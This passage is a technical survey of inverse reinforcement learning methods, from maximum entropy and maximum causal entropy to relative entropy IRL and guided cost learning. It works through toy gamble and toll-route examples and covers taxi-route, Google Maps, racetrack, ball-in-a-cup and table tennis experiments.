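If outcomes are random, a trajectory depends on luck as well as choice. Ziebart and colleagues found the full distribution intractable in 2008 and used an approximation, which multiplies each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the probabilities of its transitions:

$$P(\xi \mid w) \approx \frac{e^{w \cdot f(\xi)}}{Z(w)} \prod_t T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

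They assumed that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

A single bet shows what goes wrong. A gamble pays +2 or −2 with equal chance, and a safe action pays 0, so the two are worth the same on average. The approximation gives the gamble a weight of $\tfrac12 e^{2} + \tfrac12 e^{-2} = 3.76$ and the safe action a weight of $e^0 = 1$, so the gamble's probability is 3.76/4.76 = 0.79. The good outcome dominates because the formula exponentiates the payoffs before averaging them.

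Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the error as letting the agent obtain a lucky outcome in exchange for a penalty. A transition with probability ½ subtracts $\ln 2 = 0.69$ from the reward in the exponent, so winning the gamble looks like a sure reward of 2 − 0.69 = 1.31. They also trace the error to maximizing the entropy of whole trajectories, which is the entropy of the agent's choices plus that of the environment's transitions. Maximizing this total favours actions with unpredictable results.

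Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, maximize only the entropy of the choices. Each choice can depend on what the agent has seen so far but not on outcomes still to come, which is why they call the measure causal. The resulting policy satisfies

$$Q(s,a) = R(s) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}.$$

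These are the equations of ordinary planning, except that a soft maximum over actions replaces the hard one. In the notation of the 2008 backward pass, $V$ is $\log Z$. The new recursion averages $\log Z$ over the next states, while the old one averaged $Z$ and then took the logarithm. The log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs, so the 2008 version can overrate an uncertain action but never underrate it. The two recursions agree when outcomes are certain. For the gamble, the new average is ½(2) + ½(−2) = 0, the same as for the safe action, so each gets a probability of 0.5.

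The difference affects the rewards a learner infers. Suppose an expert takes the gamble half the time, and the unknown weight is how much the expert cares about money. Under the 2008 formula, any nonzero weight would make the gamble more likely than the safe action, so the only weight that fits is zero, meaning the expert doesn't care about money at all. Under maximum causal entropy, every weight fits. This is correct because the two options pay the same on average, so choices between them give no information about how much the expert values money.

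Ziebart and colleagues tested the causal version on a simulated helicopter with linear dynamics and random disturbances. They generated five training flights of 100 steps each by adding noise to the actions of a good hovering controller. Maximum margin planning performed poorly on these flights because no cost function had an optimal trajectory with the demonstrated features. A controller optimized for the costs learned by maximum causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost, and often better. The 2010 method still requires known dynamics, because its recursion and its forward pass both use $T$.

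The 2008 algorithm had a second problem under random dynamics. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that its two passes can compute feature averages that don't match its own formula. In the gamble, the formula gives the winning trajectory a probability of $\tfrac12 e^2/4.76 = 0.78$. The forward pass instead assigns probability 0.79 to taking the gamble and then applies the real odds, so the winning trajectory gets a probability of 0.395. Snoswell and colleagues compute the formula's probabilities exactly by summing the weights of all partial paths into each transition and all partial paths out of it, then multiplying the two sums by the transition's own weight.

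Snoswell and colleagues compared the algorithms on Frozen Lake, a grid of 16 cells with unreliable moves, using 50 demonstrations. They measured how much value the optimal policy for the learned reward loses under the true reward, summed over all states. The loss was 55 for exact computation, 634 for the 2008 algorithm and 597 for a 2010 revision of it. The formula is still unrealistic when computed exactly, since no policy can win a fair gamble 78% of the time. Even the optimal policy reached the goal in only about 82% of episodes, and the exact algorithm's error fell to zero only when they removed the failed episodes from the demonstrations. This is consistent with the formula overstating the chance of good luck, since the remaining demonstrations were all successes. They did not test maximum causal entropy in this comparison.

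### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

On a road network, each turn leads to a known road segment with certainty, so the original formula applies without the approximation. Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They matched the traces to a map of the Pittsburgh area, with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions at intersections as actions. This gave about 13,000 trips. After removing trips that were very short, circular or noisy, they trained on 20% of the rest and tested on the other 80% (7,403 trips).

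Each path had 22 features: the miles driven on each category of road type, speed and number of lanes, and the number of each kind of turn. A destination is a state where costs stop, so trips to different places are slightly different decision problems that share one set of weights. Given a test trip's start and end, each model predicted the route:

| Model | Average distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least 90% shared | Average log probability of the real route |
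|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by road speed | 72.4% | 43.1% | |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | |
| Action-by-action model, most likely path | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Action-by-action model, lowest-cost path | 77.7% | 50.8% | |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy was significantly better than every alternative on each measure. On nearly complete matches, it beat maximum margin planning by 6.4 points but the better action-by-action model by only 2.2. That action-by-action model, which gave path 3 half the probability in the earlier example, also treats drivers as noisy, so most of the improvement over the margin method came from allowing for noise and less from comparing whole paths.

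The fitted weights can easily be read as penalties in seconds. Besides penalties for turns and different roads, the model learned a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for every segment, which discourages routes made of many short streets. Ziebart and colleagues also used the path probabilities to guess where a driver was going. Once a driver has gone from A to B, Bayes' rule compares, for each possible destination, the total weight of all paths there from B with the total weight of all paths there from A. A driver heading west is probably not going to an eastern destination, because few sensible routes there begin by going west. Maximum margin planning cannot make this inference because it doesn't assign probabilities to paths.

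To speed up training and limit the influence of circular routes, Ziebart and colleagues summed over a smaller fixed set of reasonably good paths instead of every path through the city. The Pittsburgh results therefore don't test the full two-pass algorithm on a large map.

Snoswell and colleagues ran a test of that kind with taxi data from Porto, Portugal. Their map had 292,604 road segments and 594,933 turns, and they trained on 13,551 trips with 14 features. Their exact algorithm predicted routes better than always taking the shortest path. The 2008 algorithm did much worse than the shortest path, matching roughly a tenth as much of the distance. The Porto map is deterministic, so random dynamics cannot explain this. A likelier cause is that the 2008 algorithm assumes demonstrations of equal length, and the Porto trips varied from 5 to 400 segments. The exact algorithm handles varying lengths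 by adding an artificial final state where shorter trips wait without penalty. This padding doesn't change the learned reward, and it makes computing time grow in proportion to the length of the longest trip rather than its square. Training one model took about eight hours on a 24-core machine.

### Nonlinear rewards

The two passes need a reward for every state, but those rewards can come from any source. Later researchers could therefore replace the weighted sum with a more flexible function and keep the rest of the method.

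Levine, Popović and Koltun introduced Gaussian process IRL in 2011. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which inputs with similar features tend to have similar values. The method searches for the most probable combination of reward values at a limited set of points and settings for how much each feature matters, given the demonstrations and the assumption that smoother reward functions are more likely. It scores the demonstrations with a maximum entropy model, so it still has to solve the decision problem with known dynamics at each update.

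Deep maximum entropy IRL, which Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner proposed in 2015, uses a neural network instead. For a reward $r_\theta(s,a)$ with network parameters $\theta$, the gradient is

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \sum_{s,a} \big[ D_E(s,a) - D_\theta(s,a) \big] \nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(s,a),$$

where $D_E$ counts the expert's visits to each state-action pair and $D_\theta$ counts the visits the model expects. The two passes produce the bracket, and backpropagation, the usual way to train a network, does the rest. For a linear reward, $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$ is just the feature vector, and the formula reduces to demonstrated minus expected features.

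Gleave and Toyer point out that a nonlinear reward loses the original justification, because the solution no longer comes from maximizing entropy while matching fixed feature averages. The solution is still a maximum likelihood estimate, and they report that it seems to work well in practice. When a network represents the reward, the likelihood isn't concave in general, so training can end at a poor solution. A network removes the need for a linear reward, but calculating $D_\theta$ still requires the transition probabilities.

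### Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues applied these methods to a road graph with 200 million states. The graph supplies the dynamics because its states are road segments, its actions are permitted turns, and each turn leads to one segment. The recorded trips came from two weeks of navigation data that Google had anonymized, and a typical car trip was 9.7 km long and crossed about 100 segments. Learning the reward and using it to find routes required only these trips and the map, so the method is both model-based and offline.

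Learning a reward is more practical than copying drivers' turns because the right turn at a junction depends on the destination, and 200 million possible destinations for each of 200 million road segments make $4 \times 10^{16}$ combinations. A reward for each segment and turn does not depend on the destination, so Google can compute the rewards once, store them, and answer each request with a fast search for the path with the highest total reward.

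Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each. They merged segments that have only one way out and split junctions with unusually many exits, which made training 2.7 times faster with almost no effect on accuracy. They also started the backward pass from the best path to the destination, which an ordinary shortest-path search finds with little computation, instead of from zero everywhere except the destination. This starting point is closer to the final answer and saved 16% of the training time. When rewards came close to zero, they saw spikes in the loss, as the eigenvalue condition predicts, and controlled them with careful starting values, learning rates and stopping rules. Training the final global model took 1.4 years of GPU time, spread over a large cluster.

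Worldwide, that model predicted the driver's exact route on 49.6% of trips, compared with 42.8% for travel times with hand-tuned penalties. The headline improvement of 16% is this gain in relative terms. The 24% figure for two-wheelers comes from nine metropolitan areas because Barnes and colleagues had no global two-wheeler data.

The differences among the noisy-driver methods were small. In the nine areas, the action-by-action model with a linear reward exactly matched about as many car trips as maximum entropy did, so the advantage that Ziebart and colleagues found for maximum entropy in Pittsburgh did not recur. The best algorithm, which treats only the first ten steps as noisy, beat deep maximum entropy by 0.23 percentage points for cars, with a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The algorithm's faster training is a better reason to prefer it.

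A neural network alone raised maximum entropy's exact-match rate for cars by about 0.2 points, far less than a separate weight for each road segment did. Some of those separate weights corrected errors in the map. In Nottingham, the data marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, but drivers used the road anyway. The model learned a large positive adjustment for that segment, which cancelled the penalty for private roads. Such a weight improves predictions, but it reflects a data error rather than a driver preference and doesn't help on other roads.

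## 2011: relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning from sampled trajectories

Maximum entropy IRL uses the transition probabilities twice in every update, so it can't be used for tasks such as tossing a ball on a string into a cup, where nobody has an accurate model of how the ball will swing. In *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011) replaced both uses with an average over sampled trajectories.

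"Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" acknowledges that a model-free reinforcement learning algorithm could replace the planner in most earlier methods, but it would usually need many trials for every new reward. Relative entropy IRL collects trajectories once and reuses them in every update, without searching for a policy while it learns the reward.

### Staying close to a baseline

The designer first chooses a baseline policy, such as one that picks actions uniformly at random. Following it in the environment gives each trajectory $\xi$ a probability $P_0(\xi)$. The method then looks for the distribution $P$ that is closest to $P_0$ while roughly matching the demonstrated feature totals $\tilde f$:

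$$\min_P \sum_{\xi} P(\xi) \log \frac{P(\xi)}{P_0(\xi)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Big| \sum_{\xi} P(\xi) f_i(\xi) - \tilde f_i \Big| \le \epsilon_i \ \text{ for each feature } i, \quad \sum_{\xi} P(\xi) = 1.$$

The method minimizes the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between $P$ and the baseline distribution. This divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as $P$ puts more probability on trajectories that are rare under the baseline.

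Solving this with multipliers, as in maximum entropy IRL, gives almost the same formula, with the baseline probability as an extra factor:

$$P(\xi \mid w) = \frac{P_0(\xi)\, e^{w \cdot f(\xi)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\xi} P_0(\xi)\, e^{w \cdot f(\xi)}.$$

The multipliers $w$ are again the weights of a linear reward, and the best ones maximize

$$g(w) = w \cdot \tilde f - \log Z(w) - \sum_i \epsilon_i |w_i|,$$

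which is concave. Its slope in the direction of $w_i$ is the demonstrated total minus the expected total, minus $\epsilon_i$ if the weight is positive or plus $\epsilon_i$ if it is negative.

The last term penalizes large weights. If the other weights already bring a feature within its tolerance, that feature's own weight stays at zero. Boularias and colleagues set the tolerances with Hoeffding's inequality:

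$$\epsilon_i = r_i \, \frac{1-\gamma^{H+1}}{1-\gamma} \sqrt{\frac{-\ln(1-\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $r_i$ is the range of the feature, $n$ the number of demonstrations, $H$ their length and $\delta$ the confidence level. These tolerances can be very loose. With ten demonstrations of 40 steps, a discount factor of 0.99 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 13 for a feature that is either 0 or 1 at each step. The largest possible total for such a feature is about 33.

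### How the transition probabilities cancel

The slope of $g$ contains the expected feature totals under $P$, and $P$ depends on the unknown dynamics through $P_0$. Importance sampling removes this dependence. It estimates an average under one distribution from samples drawn from another by giving more weight to samples that are more likely under the first. Here the samples come from a behaviour policy $\pi_b$, which may differ from the baseline policy $\pi_0$.

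1. The baseline probability of a trajectory is a product of two parts, $P_0(\xi) = D(\xi)\,U(\xi)$. The environment contributes the starting state and the transitions, and the baseline policy contributes the actions:
$$D(\xi) = d_0(s_1)\prod_t T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad U(\xi) = \prod_t \pi_0(a_t \mid s_t).$$
2. The fitted distribution is therefore
$$P(\xi \mid w) = \frac{D(\xi)\,U(\xi)\,e^{w \cdot f(\xi)}}{Z(w)}.$$
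3. The behaviour policy acts in the same environment, so it produces the trajectory with probability $D(\xi)\,B(\xi)$, where $B(\xi) = \prod_t \pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)$.
4. Importance sampling divides the probability in step 2 by the one in step 3. The factor $D(\xi)$ appears in both and cancels:
$$\frac{P(\xi \mid w)}{D(\xi)\,B(\xi)} = \frac{1}{Z(w)} \cdot \frac{U(\xi)}{B(\xi)}\, e^{w \cdot f(\xi)}.$$
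5. $Z(w)$ is still a sum over all trajectories, but it equals the average of $\rho(\xi) = \frac{U(\xi)}{B(\xi)}\, e^{w \cdot f(\xi)}$ under the behaviour policy. The same $N$ samples can estimate it, which gives
$$\sum_{\xi} P(\xi \mid w)\, f(\xi) \approx \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \rho(\xi_j)\, f(\xi_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \rho(\xi_j)}.$$

The final formula contains only action probabilities and feature totals. The dynamics still affect the estimate, because likely transitions appear in the samples more often than unlikely ones. When the weights change, only the factor $e^{w \cdot f(\xi)}$ changes, so the program can recalculate every $\rho$ without a new trial.

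The samples can be old logs, but the reward has to be linear in features chosen in advance, and the learner needs the probability with which the behaviour policy chose each logged action. These probabilities are easy to get if a program produced the log. If people produced it, someone has to estimate them from the log, and the errors multiply across the steps of a trajectory. If every estimate in a 40-step trajectory is 20% too low, its weight is off by a factor of several thousand compared with a trajectory whose estimates are right.

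Using the behaviour policy as the baseline avoids the problem, since $U$ and $B$ are then equal and cancel too. The learned reward then describes how the expert differs from whoever produced the log. The log has to cover the trajectories that matter but, as Arora and Doshi also note, the expert doesn't have to be optimal.

### The ten trips, with a log in place of a map

The driver's ten trips average 2.3 units of time and 0.8 of toll. Suppose the learner has no list of routes, only a log of ten trips by other drivers. These drivers choose route A with probability 0.2 and routes B and C with probability 0.4 each, and the log has two trips on A, four on B and four on C. The baseline is uniform, and the tolerances are zero.

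| Route | Time, toll | Logged trips | Baseline ÷ behaviour | Share with zero weights | Share after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 2 | 1.67 | 1/3 | 0.7 |
| B | 3, 0 | 4 | 0.83 | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| C | 3, 1 | 4 | 0.83 | 1/3 | 0.1 |

With zero reward weights, each trip on A counts twice as much as a trip on B or C, which exactly offsets A's rarity in the log. The expected time is 2.67 and the expected toll is 0.67, so the first gradient is (2.3 − 2.67, 0.8 − 0.67) = (−0.37, +0.13). Maximum entropy IRL, using the full list of routes, takes the same first step, and both methods end at the same reward weights, −1.946 for time and −0.693 for tolls.

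If the learner used the other drivers' behaviour as the baseline instead, the weight on time would be −2.639. This driver takes A more often than a uniform chooser would, and the other drivers take it less often, so the reward would have to account for a larger difference.

The fitted shares also show how much the result depends on a few trips, since two logged trips on A now carry 70% of the weight. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) defines it through the ratio of two variances, that of an estimate from direct samples of the target distribution and that of the reweighted estimate. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives the common formula in two steps. For a quantity $f$ with true average $I$, the variance of the reweighted estimate is approximately

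$$\frac{1}{N} \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\rho^2 (f - I)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}[\rho]^2}.$$

Treating $(f - I)^2$ as unrelated to the weights then gives

$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx N\, \frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho]^2}{\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]} \approx \frac{\big(\sum_j \rho_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \rho_j^2}.$$

The effective size of the ten logged trips falls from 9 at the start of training to 3.9 at the end. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) calls the formula a loose approximation because it doesn't depend on which quantity the weights are used to average.

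### When the log never contains the best route

Drivers who choose A with probability 0.2 will produce ten trips without A about 11% of the time. Suppose the log has five trips on B and five on C. Every logged trip takes 3 units of time, so the expected time is 3 under any reward weights, and the gradient on the time weight stays at 2.3 − 3 = −0.7. With a step size of 0.1, the weight reaches −70 after a thousand steps and keeps falling, because the log contains no fast trips for the method to make more likely.

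The toll weight converges to the wrong value. The demonstrated average toll of 0.8 came mostly from route A. Without A in the log, the model can match that average only by assigning a probability of 0.8 to C and 0.2 to B. This requires a toll weight of $+\ln 4 = 1.386$, which wrongly implies that the driver prefers to pay tolls.

The effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem. It is 7.4 at this toll weight, well above the 3.9 from the log that gave the right answer, because the formula only measures how evenly the weight is spread over the trips in the log. The gradient is a better check, because a component that stays constant as the weights change means that the log cannot match that feature. A tolerance above 0.7 on time would stop the method from diverging, but it would keep the time weight at zero, which would imply that the driver doesn't care about time.

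### Random outcomes

With a uniform baseline, five available actions and trajectories of fixed length $H$, $U(\xi)$ is $(1/5)^H$ for every trajectory. This constant cancels against the same constant in $Z$, leaving

$$P(\xi \mid w) \propto d_0(s_1)\, e^{w \cdot f(\xi)} \prod_t T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Ziebart and colleagues used this approximation for random dynamics in 2008, and it has the same bias here. It again gives the gamble between +2 and −2 a probability of 0.79, although the gamble's expected reward is no higher than the safe action's.

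A larger log wouldn't help, because the estimate would still converge to 0.79. Another baseline could make the agent less likely to gamble, but the fitted distribution would still give it a 98% chance of winning when it does. This happens because the optimization allows any distribution over trajectories, including ones that no policy could produce.

This also weakens the guarantee by Boularias and colleagues (2011) that the policy extracted from $P$ earns within $\sum_i \epsilon_i |w_i|$ of the expert's return. The constraints ensure this for $P$ itself, but the bound holds for a policy only if the policy can reproduce $P$'s feature totals, which may be impossible when outcomes are random.

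### Long trajectories

The ratio $U/B$ is a product with one factor per step, so small differences between the two policies build up quickly. Suppose there are five actions, and the behaviour policy chooses one of them with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.05. The baseline is uniform. At each step the factor is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 with probability 0.8, and 0.2/0.05 = 4 with probability 0.2. Its average is 1, and its average square is

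$$0.8 \times 0.25^2 + 0.2 \times 4^2 = 3.25.$$

Over 40 steps, the average squared weight is $3.25^{40}$, or about $3 \times 10^{20}$. With zero reward weights, the effective sample size formula then implies that the learner needs about that many logged trajectories to get as much information as one trajectory from the uniform policy. A typical logged trajectory has 32 common actions and 8 rare ones, which gives it a weight of about $4 \times 10^{-15}$. The average weight is still 1 because of trajectories with far more of the rare actions, which no realistic log will contain.

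In practice, the weights in a log of this kind will differ by many orders of magnitude, and the one or two largest will determine the gradient, so a new log would give a completely different answer.

Researchers have studied this problem mostly in off-policy evaluation, which estimates from one policy's logs how much reward another policy would earn. In *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) analyse an agent that can step clockwise or anticlockwise around a ring of states. If the logged policy steps clockwise 80% of the time and the target policy 20% of the time, their formula also gives a growth factor of 3.25 per step. Dividing by the sum of the weights, as relative entropy IRL does, often reduces the variance, but they prove that the error in this example still grows exponentially with trajectory length.

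Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) prove in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* that such an estimator can need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories to reduce its squared error by a constant, which is about a trillion trajectories when $H$ is 40 steps. Later methods for fixed datasets often avoid these products. Liu and colleagues, for instance, reweight single state-action pairs instead of whole trajectories.

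If the baseline is the behaviour policy, the ratio is 1 at every step and this source of variance disappears, but the factor $e^{w \cdot f(\xi)}$ remains. If the best logged trajectory has a total reward 10 units above the rest, it gets about 22,000 times the weight of each of the others. A random policy rarely behaves like an expert, so as the reward improves, the estimate tends to depend on fewer samples. In 2016, guided cost learning addressed this problem by updating the sampling policy to follow the current reward.

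### The tests of 2011

Boularias and colleagues compared their method with two others that handle unknown dynamics. The first estimated a transition matrix from uniformly sampled trajectories and ran maximum entropy IRL on it. The second replaced the planner in maximum margin planning with SARSA, an algorithm that learns the value of actions by trial and error. They tested both alternatives on a simulated racetrack. They also tested the first on a gridworld and a model-free form of the second on the ball-in-a-cup game.

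The racetrack had 5,100 states, each a combination of position and velocity. The five actions were speeding up or slowing down along either axis, and doing nothing. Attempts to change speed succeeded 90% of the time at low speed and 20% at high speed. The true reward was 5 for finishing and −1 for leaving the track. There were three reward features, one for finishing, one for leaving the track and a constant. The IRL methods had ten expert demonstrations of 40 steps each, plus a varying number of sampled trajectories.

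Both entropy methods learned rewards close to the true one, and the resulting policies were nearly optimal. But the setup made the model easy to learn. The program was given the possible next states and only had to estimate the chance of success. Every race also began on the same line, so a small sample was enough.

Maximum margin planning with SARSA did much worse, even though the comparison favored it. The reported number of trajectories is the number SARSA used in each weight update step. With 1,000 trajectories per step and 100 steps, it would run 100,000 trials, while relative entropy IRL would reuse the same 1,000 throughout.

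A simple form of behavioural cloning, which copied the expert's action from the nearest demonstrated states, became optimal after about 100 demonstrations. It needed ten times as many demonstrations as the IRL methods but no sampled trajectories. However, it measured the distance between states by the shortest possible path, which requires knowing which transitions can occur.

The gridworld had 2,500 cells, four actions that succeeded 70% of the time, and a random starting cell. The goal in one corner had a reward of 1, and about a third of the other cells had a reward of −1. Maximum entropy IRL with the learned model missed the reward at the goal, and its policy's average reward was zero. Relative entropy IRL learned a reward similar to the true one from ten demonstrations and only ten sampled trajectories.

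Ten trajectories of 100 steps contain 1,000 transitions, while the grid has 10,000 state-action pairs, so a model fitted to those transitions was unsurprisingly poor. A model that assumed the same success rate in every cell might have done much better. The result is good evidence against fitting a detailed model to sparse data, but not against learned models in general.

The success of relative entropy IRL with only ten random trajectories is harder to explain, since they would probably never reach the goal. The coverage failure from the route example may have been harmless here. If the goal has its own feature and no sample reaches it, the gradient on that feature stays positive and its weight keeps growing. The size of the weight is then meaningless, but its sign is correct, so a planner using this reward will head for the goal.

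In the ball-in-a-cup game, the player moves a cup so that a ball hanging from it on a string swings up and lands inside. Boularias and colleagues recorded 17 human attempts with motion capture and filtered them to fit their simulator. Ten successful attempts served as demonstrations. The reward had 29 features, including positions, velocities and whether the ball was in the cup. Each feature had a separate weight for each of ten time windows, 290 in total.

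To test the reward, they started a local policy search from the other seven recordings, which they had altered slightly so that the ball just missed. With 1,000 sampled trajectories, the search had an average success rate of 100% over three runs. The model-free version of maximum margin planning needed more trajectories. This was the most realistic of the three tests, because they considered the dynamics too hard to model accurately and didn't try the model-based method. But the search began close to a successful throw, so the result doesn't show that the learned reward could guide a robot from scratch.

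The sampled trajectories came from simulators. For the racetrack and the gridworld, Boularias and colleagues also used the true transition probabilities to compute the best policy for each learned reward, so that the quality of a policy-learning algorithm would not affect the comparison. This is sensible for comparing rewards, but a user with only logs could not do it. The experiments therefore support the claim that the method is model-free, but they did not test it offline. *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (2013) likewise describes its samples as trajectories that a stochastic policy generates in the real environment.

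### Table tennis from recordings

A later study did learn the reward entirely from recordings. *Learning Strategies in Table Tennis using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Muelling, Boularias and colleagues, 2014) used motion capture to record seven people playing against the same skilled opponent. Only one won the competitive game, taking 41 of 75 rallies, and that player's rallies served as the demonstrations. The sampled trajectories were the other six players' rallies and a cooperative game by the winner.

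They describe their baseline as uniform but do not divide by the probability of the recorded players' actions, so the baseline is in effect the mixture of recorded players. The reward then describes what set the winner apart from the others, which was what they wanted to know.

To check the reward, they left out one player at a time, learned the weights from the rest, and compared the left-out player's average reward with the winner's. They excluded the feature for winning or losing a rally so that the comparison reflected style of play. The largest gap was 0.80, for a beginner who had lost 5 to 33. The other experienced player, who lost 20 to 33, had a gap of 0.31. Playing diagonally to the opponent's backhand and placing the ball far to the side of the opponent's racket were among the features that most clearly distinguished the winner.

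One beginner didn't fit the pattern, losing 17 to 33 with a gap of only 0.11, the smallest of all. Muelling and colleagues suggest that the beginner may have chosen shots as well as the winner did but played them less accurately, or that the features may miss something important. Training a robot on the learned reward could have helped settle this, but they did not train one.

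## 2016: guided cost learning with neural network costs

Relative entropy IRL collects its samples once, so if the best trajectory is missing from them, further training cannot add it. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) updates the sampling policy along with the reward. It alternates between fitting a cost to the demonstrations and improving a policy under that cost, and the policy's trials become samples for the next fit. A neural network represents the cost, so the reward no longer has to be linear.

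### Hand-made features and badly placed samples

Finn and colleagues wanted to use IRL on real robots but saw two obstacles. The first was designing features. The ball-in-a-cup reward included an indicator for success, and the table tennis reward included the ball's distance from the opponent's elbow. Features like these already contain much of what a designer knows about the task. A network can learn a cost directly from joint angles, positions and velocities, but it can fit the same demonstrations in many more ways, most of them useless.

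The second obstacle was choosing samples for estimating the partition function. Relative entropy IRL often takes them from a random policy, which will rarely do anything useful with a seven-joint arm. Path integral IRL, introduced by Kalakrishnan and colleagues in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (2013), samples near the demonstrations instead. It assumes only that each demonstration is locally optimal, meaning better than small variations of itself, so it avoids solving the full control problem. *Goal Set Inverse Optimal Control and Iterative Re-planning* (2016) uses a version of this method to predict how people reach for objects. It draws variations from a Gaussian distribution centred on the recorded motion and discards any that collide with something.

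The original method has a linear cost and penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many of them to zero and so selects features. Arora and Doshi report that the approach scales well to large continuous problems but is sensitive to the choice of samples.

The best samples for estimating the partition function would come from the distribution that the cost implies, which is unknown until the cost has been learned. Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, had already tried to address this problem. They began with one demonstration and 50 noisy variations of it, fitted a cost, computed the best trajectory under that cost, added it to the set and repeated the process. However, their cost was linear and they assumed known dynamics.

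### The likelihood and its gradient

As in maximum entropy IRL, a trajectory $\xi$ has probability $e^{-c_\theta(\xi)}/Z$, where $c_\theta(\xi)$ is the total cost that a network with parameters $\theta$ assigns to it. With $N$ demonstrations $\xi_i$ and $M$ samples $\xi_j$ from a distribution $q$, the negative log-likelihood is approximately

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_\theta(\xi_i) + \log \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{e^{-c_\theta(\xi_j)}}{q(\xi_j)}.$$

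The first term is the average cost of the demonstrations. The second uses importance sampling to estimate $\log Z$. If $\rho_j = e^{-c_\theta(\xi_j)}/q(\xi_j)$ is the weight of sample $j$, the gradient is

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \nabla c_\theta(\xi_i) - \sum_{j} \frac{\rho_j}{\sum_k \rho_k}\, \nabla c_\theta(\xi_j).$$

A step against this gradient lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of the samples, most of all those with the largest weights. Backpropagation computes $\nabla c_\theta$, as in deep maximum entropy IRL.

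Like the 2008 method, this model is well founded only when actions have certain outcomes, as Gleave and Toyer point out.

### Sampling from a policy that improves

The algorithm starts with a random controller or one that roughly imitates the demonstrations. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Run the current policy on the robot or in a simulator and record a few trajectories.
2. Add them to the pool of samples from earlier iterations.
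3. Update the cost network, using the demonstrations and the pool.
4. Improve the policy under the new cost, using the latest trajectories.

The policy in step 4 is a linear-Gaussian controller. At each time step, its action is a linear function of the state plus Gaussian noise. To update the controller, the algorithm fits a linear approximation of the dynamics at each time step to the latest trajectories. It then applies the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method that computes the best controller for linear dynamics and a quadratic cost.

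The approximation is accurate only near the trajectories the robot has just followed, so the algorithm limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new trajectory distributions. This limit also keeps the policy from overfitting to an early, poor cost estimate.

Fitting the dynamics would normally take many trials. In the peg insertion task described below, the state has 26 dimensions and the arm has seven motors, so each regression has 33 inputs plus a constant and would need at least 34 trajectories for a unique answer. The algorithm collects five per iteration. It makes up for this by first fitting a rough model to data from neighbouring time steps and earlier iterations, where the dynamics are similar. It then uses that model as a prior for each regression, as Levine, Wagener and Abbeel explain in *Learning Contact-Rich Manipulation Skills with Guided Policy Search* (2015).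 According to *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (2018), this kind of policy search uses less data than direct policy search, but more than methods that rely fully on a learned model.

Most earlier methods solved the control problem again for every new cost, while guided cost learning makes only a small policy improvement each time. Gleave and Toyer explain that this is enough because the importance weights correct for the difference between the policy's trajectories and those that the cost implies. The policy minimizes expected cost minus entropy, so with enough training its distribution approaches $q(\xi) \propto e^{-c_\theta(\xi)}$. At that distribution all the weights are equal, so one or two trajectories no longer dominate the estimate.

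### Weights for samples from many policies

The pool contains trajectories from every earlier policy. Weighting each one by the inverse of its probability under the policy that produced it can give a huge weight to a trajectory that policy rarely produces. Suppose the first policy takes route A with probability 0.02 and a later one takes it with probability 0.5. A trip on A would count 50 times if it came from the first policy and twice if it came from the later one, although the trips are identical.

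Finn and colleagues instead treat the whole pool as coming from a mixture of the $K$ policies and use

$$z_j = \Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k(\xi_j)\Big]^{-1}$$

in place of $1/q(\xi_j)$. Both trips on A then have a factor of $1/0.26 = 3.85$.

Guided cost learning also adds the demonstrations to the pool of samples. This proved necessary with small training batches, because the loss otherwise could, and often did, fall without limit. The expert's probability of producing each demonstration is unknown, so the method fits a single Gaussian to all the demonstrations and includes it in the mixture.

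They checked these choices on a simulated point mass, with 40 demonstrations from four known distributions. The divergence between the learned and true trajectories averaged 2.3 per time step with the correct probabilities for the demonstrations and 2.7 with the estimated ones. Without importance weights, which some earlier researchers had recommended dropping, the learned trajectories had about the right mean but far too much variance. Without the entropy term in the policy update, they had no variance.

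### The unlogged route again

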